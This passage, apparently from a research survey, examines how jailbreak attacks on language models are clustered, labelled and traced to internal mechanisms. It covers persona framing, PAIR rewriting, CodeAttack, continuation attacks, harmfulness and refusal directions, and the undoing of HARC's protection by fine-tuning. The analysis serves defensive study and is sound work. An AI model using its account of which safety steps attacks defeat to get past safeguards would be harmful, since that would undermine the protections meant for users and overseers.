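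The example clusters in the paper sometimes combine different tactics and sometimes separate similar ones. One cluster is named for role-play as an entity that breaks rules. Four of its five listed definitions concern characters without ethical limits, or replacing the model's limits with the user's own, but the fifth is a threat to the model's existence, which doesn't require a character. Another cluster covers commands to behave harmfully. It includes blunt demands for harmful content, a definition about obtaining such content in disguise, and one about making the model adopt a harmful role, which seems to belong with role-play. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because a stricter one might separate the threat from the role-play but would also split more tactics that differ only in phrasing.

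#### Counting clusters

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* presents its thousands of clusters as evidence that users' tactics are varied. Separately, the two logs produced 2,526 and 3,903 clusters. Together they produced 5,688, only 741 fewer than the sum. If clusters corresponded to techniques, one would expect more overlap between two large logs of ordinary users trying to get around chatbots' rules. The two groups of users may have behaved differently, but GPT-4 may also have described the same tactic in wordings too different to be merged at the chosen threshold.

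The comparison of WildTeaming with other methods uses the same threshold of 0.75, counting two successful attacks on a request as "unique" if their similarity is below it. By this measure, WildTeaming found up to 4.6 times as many unique successful attacks as other methods, and the researchers connect this diversity with finding a broad range of vulnerabilities. However, two prompts with different wording can exploit the same vulnerability, and this measure would count them as separate attacks.

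Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, showed how much freedom an analyst has over the number of groups. They took 1,000 jailbreak prompts that language models had written by combining tactics from 500 WildTeaming clusters. GPT-4o proposed yes-or-no features of these prompts, and the researchers kept the features that most helped a language model predict the prompts' wording. They then compared attacks based on just 20 features with attacks based on the 500 clusters:

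| Target model | Success rate, 500 clusters | Success rate, 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 44.7% |

When the 20 features replaced the 500 clusters, the average success rate for finding up to five distinct attacks fell from 71.2% to 60.6% on Gemini but rose slightly on the other two models. For most purposes, the 20 overlapping features described these attacks about as well as the 500 separate clusters. Neither 20 nor 500 is a count of weaknesses. The features are no closer to causes than the clusters are, because Bravansky and colleagues selected the features for how well they predict text.

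### Asking a language model to place attacks

The alternative to clustering is to write the categories first and have a language model sort attacks into them. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) did this for the research literature. Gemini 3.1 Pro read 932 papers and extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks. The researchers then merged aliases, partly with hand-written rules, which left 2,521 attack groups. They had to merge them because papers name attacks inconsistently. For example, GCG, the gradient-based suffix attack, appeared under 29 names.

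Iyer and colleagues designed the taxonomy themselves. It has 507 leaves, 106 of which are empty because the team added attack types that none of the papers mentioned. Name matching placed only 4.8% of the attack groups, and Gemini placed the other 95.2% using a name and description it had extracted from a paper. Gemini's labels therefore depend on how a paper's authors explained their attack and how Gemini summarized the explanation.

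A second classification puts each leaf into a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets are what the attacker wants, such as bypassing safety training or stealing information. The techniques seem more causal, because each column stands for the layer of defence an attack gets past. Obfuscation, for example, covers attacks that would fail against a model that could decode every representation perfectly. This column includes GCG's suffixes, but an optimizer chose those for their effect on the model and they contain no hidden message, so it is unclear why perfect decoding would stop them.

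The researchers tested how stable the placements were by giving 200 attacks to a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same instructions. Two human experts also labelled 115 attacks independently.

| Level | Gemini and Claude agree | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Target (4 options) | 94.5% | – |
| Target and technique (24 cells) | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Leaf (507 options) | 63.0% | 70.4% |

Gemini and Claude put 39 of the 200 attacks in different cells. In 28 of these cases, their labels matched on the target (what the attacker wanted) and differed only on the technique (which defence the attack defeats). Iyer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real ambiguity in the attacks, which seems right, because a description usually includes the attacker's goal, but it would take an experiment to establish which defence fails.

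In 29 of the 34 cases where the experts chose different leaves, one expert accepted Gemini's choice and the other wanted a more specific leaf on the same branch. Sixty leaves had become catch-alls, each holding at least ten different attacks, and the largest held 126. Iyer and colleagues call their categories "design choices, not natural kinds", meaning that they don't claim to have found divisions that exist independently of the classifier. They mainly wanted to see which areas existing benchmarks miss, and the categories work well enough for that.

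*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* uses a narrower kind of labelling. A smaller language model estimates whether each prompt supports a statement describing a given technique, and the technique counts as present if the estimate exceeds 0.7. One prompt can therefore receive several labels. The researchers reviewed every label the model assigned, which removes false positives but doesn't recover techniques the model missed.

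### What agreement between labellers measures

Raw agreement can mislead, because labellers who favour the same category will often agree by luck. If two people each label 90% of prompts as role-play at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more labellers, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of labellers who chose the same category for an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool match, which equals the sum of the squared shares of each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Iyer and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for two labellers. Their experts' 70.4% agreement on leaves gave a kappa of 0.70, because chance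 agreement is close to zero with 507 leaves to choose from.

Hossain and colleagues had six small open models label each plain request and took the majority vote. They report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.053, but this low figure is weak evidence that the models labelled badly. They first reduced every label to whether it agreed with the majority, which changes what kappa measures. Suppose that, for each request, five models chose the same category and one dissented. Two-thirds of the pairs of labels would match. After the reduction, five-sixths of all labels would be "agrees", so chance agreement would be 0.72 and kappa would be −0.2.

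The kappa values for single categories look much better, from 0.37 for malware to 0.80 for password cracking, but some are based on very little data. In the password-cracking category, 83.3% of labels (five out of six) agreed with the majority. The category seems to contain a single request, so its kappa of 0.80 may only reflect five models agreeing about one sentence.

Hossain and colleagues also asked two experts to label 300 prompts. The experts chose the same category 72.6% of the time. The models' majority label matched one expert on 54.2% of prompts and the other on 64.8%. Where the experts agreed, it matched their label on 71.1% of prompts. Hossain and colleagues conclude that unanimous models are a reliable proxy for expert judgement, but the 71.1% doesn't support this because it covers all the prompts on which the experts agreed, whether or not the models were unanimous. For half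 of the 300 prompts, the winning label had only three of the six votes.

Models can agree with each other and still be inaccurate, as they were in the category for attacks using USB devices. Their kappa there was 0.65, which the paper classes as substantial agreement. The experts agreed with each other on 97.2% of the prompts in that category, but the models' label matched the experts' on none of those prompts. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on similar data may share biases, and a vote among six such models won't remove an error that most of them make.

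These labels were for topic, which a careful reader can usually identify from the request. Mechanism is harder to label, because neither a person nor a model can read the cause of a jailbreak's success from its text. Labellers might all mark the wrappers in Chowdhury and colleagues' study as role-play, with a kappa of 1, even though the persona did not account for most of the compliance. High agreement therefore only makes a category worth testing. Low agreement is more informative, because a category that labellers can't apply consistently is unlikely to track a cause or anything else.

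### Three checks on a text cluster

Simple experiments can show which features of the prompts a set of clusters reflects. In the first, an analyst applies several techniques to each of several requests and embeds every combination. If prompts with the same request but different techniques are more similar, on average, than prompts with the same technique but different requests, the clusters will tend to follow topic. The dataset that Hossain and colleagues built, with 912 strategies applied to each of 125 requests, would suit this check, although they clustered only the plain requests. Damianakis and Psounis came close to this check for prompt injection when they removed the request where they could and compared the embedding model with and without its instruction.

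In the second check, the analyst rewords a tactic and sees whether it changes cluster. For clusters of prompts, this means paraphrasing the added material. For clusters of descriptions, such as WildTeaming's, a different model could rewrite the definitions. The analyst should compare the share of reworded tactics that stay in their original cluster with the share of unrelated tactics that land there, since almost any tactic will land in a very large cluster. Iyer and colleagues ran a related test that varied the labeller instead of the description. They gave the same descriptions to a second model, and 63% of the attacks stayed in the same leaf.

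Researchers also have to test a reworded prompt on the target model to confirm that it still works. Some attacks depend on their exact wording, and a suffix of apparent gibberish can't be paraphrased. If rewording breaks the attack, a change of cluster isn't a fault in the clustering.

The third check is to keep nearly all of a prompt's wording but remove the part that makes the attack work. Wei and colleagues tested such a prompt in 2023, a neutral-greeting version of prefix injection, and it worked much less often than the original. They didn't cluster the prompts, but the two versions differ by only a few words, so most embedding models would probably place them close together, and a cluster could then include both an attack and a version of it that mostly fails.

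WildJailbreak, the WildTeaming team's training dataset, includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, so that models trained on it learn not to refuse everything that looks suspicious. An analyst could use these prompts to test whether a cluster follows jailbreak style or harmful content. They wouldn't replace the third check, because they omit the harmful request but keep the part meant to get it past the model.

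The third check is also the hardest to prepare, because the analyst has to know which part of a prompt makes the attack work. The analyst can learn this only from the target model's behaviour, and it may differ between models. The persona's internal effect mattered in only some of the models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, so the same edit to a role-play prompt could disable the attack on one model and leave it working on another.

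## Measuring which safety step an attack defeats inside the model

To investigate why a jailbreak works, researchers who have the model's weights can run the prompt, record the activations, and check whether the model represented the request as harmful and whether it was about to refuse. The averages of these two measurements over many prompts of one attack type form that type's internal signature in the model. If two attack types have clearly different signatures, they probably defeat different safety steps, even if a taxonomy puts them in the same family. Matching signatures are weaker evidence that two attack types defeat the same step, because the two measurements leave out most of what the model computes.

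### Taking the two readings

Each reading needs a direction, and the difference-of-means method gives a separate vector *v*(ℓ, *t*) for every layer ℓ and token position *t*. The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction from the last token of the full prompt. Only formatting tokens lie between these positions, so the model has processed the whole request at both positions.

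A jailbroken prompt's reading is its projection onto the direction:

reading = *h*(ℓ, *t*) · *v*(ℓ, *t*)

Some researchers also divide by the length of *h*, which makes the reading a cosine similarity. Either way, the reading is hard to interpret without comparing it to readings from plain harmful requests that the model refuses and benign requests that it answers. If an attack lowers the refusal reading to the benign level but leaves the harmfulness reading at the level of plain harmful requests, the model seems to have detected the harm without refusing. If both readings fall to the benign level, detection itself seems to have failed.

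### What the two positions track

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides the main evidence for interpreting the positions this way. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that chat models refuse harmful instructions much less often when the formatting tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

Harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart in ordinary data because a chat model refuses most harmful instructions and answers most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected instructions the model had handled wrongly, both harmful ones it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused, all without jailbreak wording. They then measured whether the activations for these instructions were closer to those for refused harmful instructions or accepted harmless ones.

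At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, whether the model went on to accept or refuse. Accepted harmful instructions were closer to other harmful ones, and refused harmless instructions were closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse, so accepted harmful instructions were grouped with accepted harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the instruction fitted the harmfulness pattern in every model.

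They also questioned their own result, because the activations at the end of the prompt might still group by harmfulness if the model had misjudged the instructions it handled wrongly. Grouping can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

### The reply-inversion test

The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But steering along either one makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone don't show that the directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would make the model answer with opposite words.

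In their reply-inversion test, Zhao and colleagues give the model an instruction and then ask whether the instruction could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that detects harm therefore has to give the agreeable answer, while a push towards refusal favours "No". Steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

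The test shows fairly clearly that the harmfulness direction isn't just another way of triggering refusal, because it pushed the answer away from "No". It gives weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless instruction and the word that a push towards refusal would favour. The answer might still have been "No" even if the refusal direction had also made the instruction seem somewhat more harmful.

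The conference slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* show that, for harmful instructions, the refusal direction turns a correct "Certainly" into "No". This would be odd if the direction made requests seem more harmful, but it fits a direction that promotes words of refusal. In an online exchange about the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. One author agreed that the direction may produce refusal words without any broader decision to decline. A low refusal reading may therefore mean only that the model is unlikely to open with such words.

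#### What jailbreaks do to the two readings

Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbroken prompts that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or templates by which group their activations resembled at each position. Refusal scores were negative overall, but some jailbreaks had high harmfulness scores. For those, the model seems to have represented the prompt as harmful and complied anyway.

The July 2025 abstract says that certain jailbreaks lower refusal signals without "reversing" the model's belief about harm, while the conference version uses "suppressing" instead. An attack that halves a harmfulness reading but leaves it on the harmful side has suppressed the reading without reversing it, so researchers describing an attack's signature should report the reading's size as well as its sign.

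Prompts of a single attack type can also differ in whether they defeat the model's recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness grouping as a detector and tested it on jailbreaks that had succeeded. For persuasion prompts on Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. So in about a quarter of the successful persuasion attacks, the activations looked harmless even at the end of the instruction. An average signature for persuasion would hide this difference between prompts.

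### Three attacks with three signatures

Chua and colleagues applied the two readings to DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. They used only successful prompts. They took the main readings at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B and did a similar analysis of Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Attack | Llama, prompt | Qwen, prompt | Both models, during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona framing) | Harmfulness high, refusal low | Both moderate to high | Grouped with plain harmful requests |
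| PAIR (iterative rewriting) | Harmfulness below benign level, refusal high | Both moderate to high, but further than DAN from plain harmful requests | Grouped with plain harmful requests |
| CodeAttack (code disguise) | Both low, close to benign | Overlaps with benign | Apart from both benign and plain harmful requests |

In Llama, the three attacks therefore differ in which readings they lower before the model writes anything. If these signatures held for whole families, persona framing, rewriting and code disguise would exploit three different weaknesses. But the comparison includes only one attack from each family, so the difference between DAN and PAIR may not hold for other persona and rewriting attacks. Testing this would take several attacks from each family, to see whether signatures vary less within families than between them.

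#### The PAIR result

In their list of contributions, Chua and colleagues write that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with their PAIR results, because successful PAIR prompts activate that direction in Llama. In the abstract, they make the more careful claim that attacks suppress either direction.

It is also unclear why the model complies when its refusal reading is high. Later computation may override the signal, or the direction, which came from plain requests, may respond to something other than refusal in PAIR's rewritten prompts.

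The harmfulness reading raises a similar doubt. Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational content, so the model represents them as even less harmful than benign prompts. However, the reading is most negative in the first and last few layers. Activations in the first layers mostly reflect the token itself and its near neighbours, so a strong effect there looks more like a difference in wording or punctuation than a judgement about harm. The late-layer effect could still be a real failure to recognise harm.

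The Qwen results are also inconsistent. Chua and colleagues describe PAIR's harmfulness reading as moderate to high at the layer they plotted, but elsewhere they say it is negative in both models. The two statements may rest on different layers or measures. Until someone resolves this, the claim that rewriting a request stops the model from recognizing it as harmful is a hypothesis about Llama only.

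#### Readings during the answer

Chua and colleagues also measured the model while it wrote. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer and built two more directions:

response harmfulness direction = mean over harmful answers − mean over benign answers

response refusal direction = mean over refusals − mean over harmful answers

They removed the model's refusal direction to obtain the harmful answers. DAN and PAIR had high readings on both response directions, while CodeAttack had weaker ones. The same three attacks therefore form three groups at the end of Llama's prompt and two groups during the answer. Neither count is the correct one, because the prompt readings show what the attack changed before the model began to write, while the response readings show how the model represents what it is writing.

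Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change course. The harmfulness readings support the first part. The refusal readings are more ambiguous because of how the directions are built. In Llama, the two response directions have a positive cosine similarity (0.27), so harmful answers must on average score higher than benign answers on the refusal direction. A raised refusal reading may therefore accompany any harmful text, even when the model is not close to refusing. In Qwen, the cosine similarity is 0.69, so the two readings are even less independent.

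The researchers also took each category's response reading at the token where it peaked. This allows for attacks whose answers turn harmful at different points, but it could make the categories look more alike than they would at a fixed token.

#### Training the two signals to rise together

If some attacks leave one signal intact, tying the signals together might stop them. HARC, short for "harmfulness-and-refusal coupling", is a fine-tuning method built on this idea. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty at each chosen layer is:

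penalty = max(0, *m* − *p*₁) + max(0, *m* − *p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the cosines with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *m* is a target of 0.5. The penalty is zero only when both cosines reach the target. For a harmless prompt, the penalty applies to any cosine above zero. The method also adds similar penalties during the answer, ordinary refusal training, and a term that keeps the model's behaviour on benign prompts close to the original.

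Chua and colleagues tested the result on four attacks, with a judge rating each answer from 1 to 5. Their "attack success rate" is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful, or that every answer got a mild rating of 2.

| Model | Test | Original model | Refusal training only | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
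| | CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 |
| | Mean of four attacks | 0.430 | 0.157 | 0.092 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| | CodeAttack | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |
| | Mean of four attacks | 0.632 | 0.257 | 0.133 |

HARC also kept average scores on general tasks about the same, and the share of safe prompts that Llama refused on one test fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Refusal training alone raised that share to 23.9%. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, HARC brought three of the attacks below 0.01 and CodeAttack from 0.688 to 0.242. Someone with the weights can easily remove the protection, since fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples undid it.

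CodeAttack seems to have resisted the training because its activations lie nearly at right angles to both directions. According to Chua and colleagues, this left the coupling penalty with almost no signal to strengthen. After training, DAN and PAIR prompts moved towards plain harmful requests, but CodeAttack prompts stayed near the benign ones.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the training prompts may have included little that looked like code. In the table, refusal training on the same prompts as HARC, but without any coupling, also lowered PAIR's score sharply and failed against CodeAttack. The comparison is limited to PAIR and CodeAttack because DAN has a signature but wasn't tested, and the paper gives no signature for the other two tested attacks.

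A comparison of partial versions of the method is also inconclusive. In Llama, coupling only during the answer worked better against CodeAttack than coupling only on the prompt (0.220 against 0.270), as one would expect if the harm first becomes visible in the answer. In Qwen, coupling only on the prompt worked better (0.270 against 0.330).

### Role-play with matched requests

DAN's signature in Llama agrees with what Chowdhury and colleagues found for their own role-play wrappers, even though they used matched harmful and benign requests. Because both requests sit inside the same wrapper, subtracting one average from the other removes most of what the wrapper contributes by itself. The formula for how much of the contrast survives is:

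retained contrast = (wrapped contrast · plain contrast) ÷ (length of plain contrast)²

This score stayed high over the words of the request but fell close to zero at the tokens that introduce the reply. The score can fall because the contrast shrinks or because it changes direction, and Chowdhury and colleagues found both. In Gemma, when the wrapper overturned a refusal, the contrast kept about 95% of its length over the request but only 25% at the start of the reply.

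In the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts included a short system message (an instruction that developers place before the user's text) and the wrapped prompts didn't, so some of the change might come from removing that message. Gemma's format doesn't allow system messages, and the pattern still appeared there, with scores of 0.80 over the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

These results support the view that role-play weakens the link between recognizing harm and refusing. But the link is inferred from two measurements, and Chowdhury and colleagues say they haven't identified the process that carries the signal from one position to the other. The internal changes also affect more than safety. When the researchers reversed the change associated with adding a scenario, refusals of benign requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

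A retained contrast is computed from averages, so it describes a group of prompts. It can show that a set of role-play jailbreaks shares a pattern on average, but it can't assign a single new prompt to a group. Projections like those of Chua and colleagues can assign single prompts, but they control less well for wording.

### When the same components do different jobs

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue text that has already begun. It examines individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

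Deng and colleagues switched off influential attention heads one at a time. If the attack then succeeded more often, they called the head a safety head, and if it succeeded less often, a continuation head. In Llama 2, the attack worked on 16.0% of requests from one benchmark. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold lowered this to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. They conclude that the attack succeeds when the model's tendency to continue the text outweighs the effect of the safety heads.

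A safety head could matter because it helps the model recognize harm or because it helps the model refuse. To find out which, Deng and colleagues used a version of the reply-inversion test on plain instructions:

| Share of harmful instructions the model called harmful | Safety heads off | Normal | Safety heads amplified fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.5% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1% | 97.1% | 44.6% |

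Llama 2 recognized far fewer harmful instructions without its safety heads, so those heads seem responsible for recognizing them. In Qwen, removing the safety heads changed nothing, but amplifying them produced many wrong answers. Deng and colleagues interpret this as amplification pushing the model towards refusal, which in this test means answering "No".

The Llama result is stronger evidence because switching heads off shows which functions depend on them, while a fivefold amplification could disturb Qwen in ways unrelated to refusal. Harmless instructions don't help settle whether it does, because their correct answer is already "No". If the interpretation is right, though, the same attack has to overcome recognition heads in one model and refusal heads in the other.

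Deng and colleagues describe suffix and prefill attacks as continuation attacks too, which would make them part of a family defined by mechanism. But they tested only one attack and left suffixes and role-play to future work. This grouping is therefore a prediction, which researchers could check by switching off the same attention heads under each attack.

### What can distort a signature

#### Failed attacks

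Most attack types succeed on some requests and fail on others. Chowdhury and colleagues analyzed successes and failures separately, and the contrast at the start of the reply was stronger when the model still refused. If they had averaged all the cases together, two attack types that cause the same internal failure could have had different signatures merely because one succeeds more often.

If researchers keep only successful attacks, the refusal readings will tend to be low whatever the attacks did earlier, because this reading comes from the last token before the reply. Low refusal readings across several attack types are therefore poor evidence of a shared cause. The harmfulness reading comes from an earlier token and is probably a better guide to how attacks differ. Ideally, researchers would report both readings separately for successful and failed attacks.

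A model can also refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, because models usually choose words with some randomness. The activations before the reply are identical in both cases. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 20 responses to each prompt and recorded how often the model didn't refuse. A researcher could use such a rate to compare prompts that nearly always succeed with prompts that nearly always fail, and treat the ones in between separately.

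A model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. Chowdhury and colleagues' group of overturned refusals includes answers that were not harmful, so they measured harmful compliance separately.

#### The choice of layer

The choice of layer can determine whether a researcher can distinguish harmfulness from refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for the two are most alike around layer 12 and separate in the late layers. Chua and colleagues describe all the directions at layer 12 as sharing a single axis. Harmfulness and refusal readings taken there would rise and fall together, so a researcher would probably miss DAN's combination of high harmfulness and low refusal.

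Qwen has no such peak around layer 12, so a layer number that works for one model may not work for another. Across five model families, the two prompt directions were most distinct in Llama and Gemma and overlapped more in Mistral and Qwen. Where they overlap, measuring both gives little more information than measuring one.

Choosing the layer where the directions differ most also makes it easier to find a split between harmfulness and refusal. The best safeguard is to plot the readings for every layer, as Chua and colleagues did. In Llama, CodeAttack's harmfulness reading stayed near zero at every layer, and DAN's stayed high from layer 12 to layer 28, so neither result depends on the choice of layer 27.

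#### Style and topic

A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. Chua and colleagues took harmful prompts from AdvBench, where many requests are one-line commands, and harmless ones from UltraChat, which contains ordinary chat prompts, so their directions could partly track the difference between short commands and conversation. An attack that rewrites a command as a long, polite question would then lower the reading even if the model recognized the harm as well as before.

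Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that separated malicious from benign prompts with over 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but often failed on new datasets. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for one malicious dataset caught only 41.7% of the requests in AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar. Llama's probe classified only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench requests as benign. After a further paraphrase that kept the innocent meaning, it classified 96.0% as benign. The probe was evidently responding to how malicious requests tend to be phrased. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to a model, did almost as well as the probes on familiar data.

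These probes read the last layer at the last token and weren't differences of means, so the numbers don't carry over directly to harmfulness directions. But the same remedy applies to those directions. Researchers can build a direction from harmful and benign requests with the same form, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, and can also put benign requests inside each jailbreak. If a jailbreak shifts the reading of a benign request as far as that of a harmful one, the shift isn't specific to harm.

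Matched requests also need care. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote theirs by hand without independent validation, and later found that one "benign" counterpart was still harmful and another was malformed. Removing the two barely changed their later intervention results.

A request's topic can also distort an attack's signature. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, which follows the open model Olmo 3 7B through training, reports that the directions for different kinds of harm share a structured space but never merge into one. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) found that separate probes for subcategories of harm were accurate across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B.

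If the harmful prompts used to compute a direction are mostly about hacking, a jailbroken request about fraud may score low on it because of its topic. If one attack type is then tested on hacking requests and another on fraud requests, that low score would make the second attack appear to defeat recognition. Using the same requests for every attack type prevents this, and reporting results by topic shows whether a signature holds across kinds of harm.

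#### The training run

Even a carefully measured signature may hold for only one copy of a model. Chang and colleagues safety-trained 75 models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. The researchers repeated the safety training with a second seed, for a total of 150 models with a billion parameters each, and compared which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on each model.

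After correction for sampling noise, the success rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two copies of the same pretrained model, 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and 0.779 between models that also differed in data. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs with different safety-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

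Chang and colleagues measured refusals, not activations, so different seeds might still produce the same signatures. Their models are also much smaller than those in the studies of model internals. But if chance in pretraining changes which jailbreaks work, it could plausibly change which safety step they defeat. We can't tell from a single released model whether its signature would reappear after retraining.

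Some of the variation comes from how templates combine with requests. When Chang and colleagues subtracted each template's overall strength and each request's overall difficulty, the gap between the correlation among copies of one pretrained model and the correlation among models from different seeds grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So a template that is strong on average may fail on particular requests in one model but succeed on them in a nearly identical one. Averaging over requests to get one signature per attack type would hide these differences, so researchers should also check how much the readings vary across requests.

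## Borrowing tests of shared cause from biological classification

Once researchers have internal signatures, they can test whether attacks in the same text-based family also look alike inside the model. With only a few dozen attacks, some families will look uniform by luck, so the comparison needs rules. Biologists have long faced a similar problem in deciding what resemblance between organisms is evidence of, and they developed ways to check whether one set of traits supports a grouping based on another. Several of these checks work for jailbreaks, but the idea of common ancestry, which motivated most of them, applies much less well.

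### Similarity against descent

*Astrocladistics* (Fraix-Burnet, Choler and colleagues, 2006) describes three ways to compare the products of evolution, which are by appearance, by overall similarity and by common history. Until the 18th century, naturalists used appearance, choosing one or a few obvious features. Because these choices were subjective, their classifications multiplied and contradicted one another. Jailbreak taxonomies that sort prompts by their most noticeable technique risk the same outcome.

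In 1763, the French naturalist Michel Adanson proposed classifying organisms by every known feature, so that the classifier would not have to choose which ones mattered. Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath turned this idea into a statistical method, phenetics, in the late 1950s. A pheneticist measures dozens of features, gives them equal weight, computes how similar each pair of organisms is, and groups the most similar ones. According to the University of Maryland's *Phylogenetic Systematics*, pheneticists considered the evolutionary tree fundamentally unknowable, so they tried to classify by similarity alone. One advantage of the method is that anyone with the same measurements can repeat every step.

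The German entomologist Willi Hennig took the opposite view in *Phylogenetic Systematics* (1966), arguing that biology's general reference system should be the one based on descent. In this approach, now called cladistics, a proper group consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. A resemblance counts as evidence for such a group only if it is an innovation that arose in the group's own ancestor, because organisms outside the group may share older features.

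Songbirds show how the two approaches can disagree. Biologists once divided them into two groups, Corvida and Passerida, and overall similarity seemed to support both. But the Corvida are many separate lineages, each about as distantly related to the others as to the Passerida. They resemble each other because they changed less and so kept features that the ancestors of all songbirds already had.

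Cladistics has largely replaced phenetics for working out evolutionary relationships. Biologists still use overall similarity to tell closely related species apart, and they still use some phenetic algorithms to approximate family trees quickly.

Clustering jailbreaks by their text embeddings is a form of phenetics, but it is harder to inspect than Sokal and Sneath's method. Their method starts from a list of features that a critic can examine, whereas the numbers in an embedding have no names. If a cluster of prompts reflects length or language, a critic can't tell that from the embedding alone.

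Hennig's rule about older features also has a rough counterpart for jailbreaks. The natural baseline is the plain harmful request, which the model recognizes as harmful and refuses. Two attacks that leave the harmfulness reading high share that feature with every undisguised harmful request. This suggests that neither attack works by defeating recognition, but it doesn't show that they work in the same way. A shared departure from the baseline is better evidence of a shared mechanism, particularly if it is more specific than a low refusal reading, such as a loss of the harmfulness signal at particular layers.

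### Homology, convergence and Patterson's three tests

Biologists call a similarity homologous if two organisms inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if it arose independently in each lineage. Whether a feature is homologous can depend on how one describes it. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, because the common ancestor had forelimbs, but not as wings, because that ancestor couldn't fly. Similarly, *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* notes that wings can't define a group of animals that includes birds, bats and insects, but they do define the winged insects, which inherited them from a single ancestor.

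Claims that two jailbreaks are the same kind of attack also need to state the level of comparison. Persona framing and prefill may be the same kind in terms of training but different kinds in terms of internal failure.

In 1982, the palaeontologist Colin Patterson set out three tests for a proposed homology.

The first test is similarity in structure and position. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same major bones (the humerus, radius and ulna) in the same relative positions. Such a match is a reason to propose a homology, which the other tests may then reject.

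The second test is conjunction. Two features can't be the same feature in different animals if one animal has both. Flies have a pair of wings and, behind them, a pair of small club-shaped organs called halteres. The halteres correspond to a dragonfly's hind wings. They can't correspond to its front wings, because the fly has front wings as well as halteres.

A proposed homology passes the third test, congruence, if it agrees with the groups that other features support. Mammals and birds are both warm-blooded, which would suggest that they belong together if the trait were a homology. But most other evidence places birds with crocodiles and other reptiles, so biologists infer that warm-bloodedness evolved twice.

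The tests give less clear results in real cases. *Evidence for gill slits and a pharynx in Cambrian vetulicolians* applies them to fossil animals with openings along their sides. If the openings are gill slits, the animals may belong with the deuterostomes, the large group that includes vertebrates and starfish. Similarity is the weakest part of the case, because no other deuterostome has openings quite like these. Conjunction gives some support, because no other structure in the fossils is a better candidate for gill slits. The paper treats congruence as the most important of the three tests.

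Similarity has the same limited role for jailbreaks as it has in biology. Conjunction is less useful. Finding two techniques in one prompt shows that they are distinct, but not that they have different causes, because an attacker can exploit one weakness twice in the same prompt. For example, the strongest single attack that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 contained both prefix injection and refusal suppression, and they attribute both to competing objectives.

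### Where the analogy breaks

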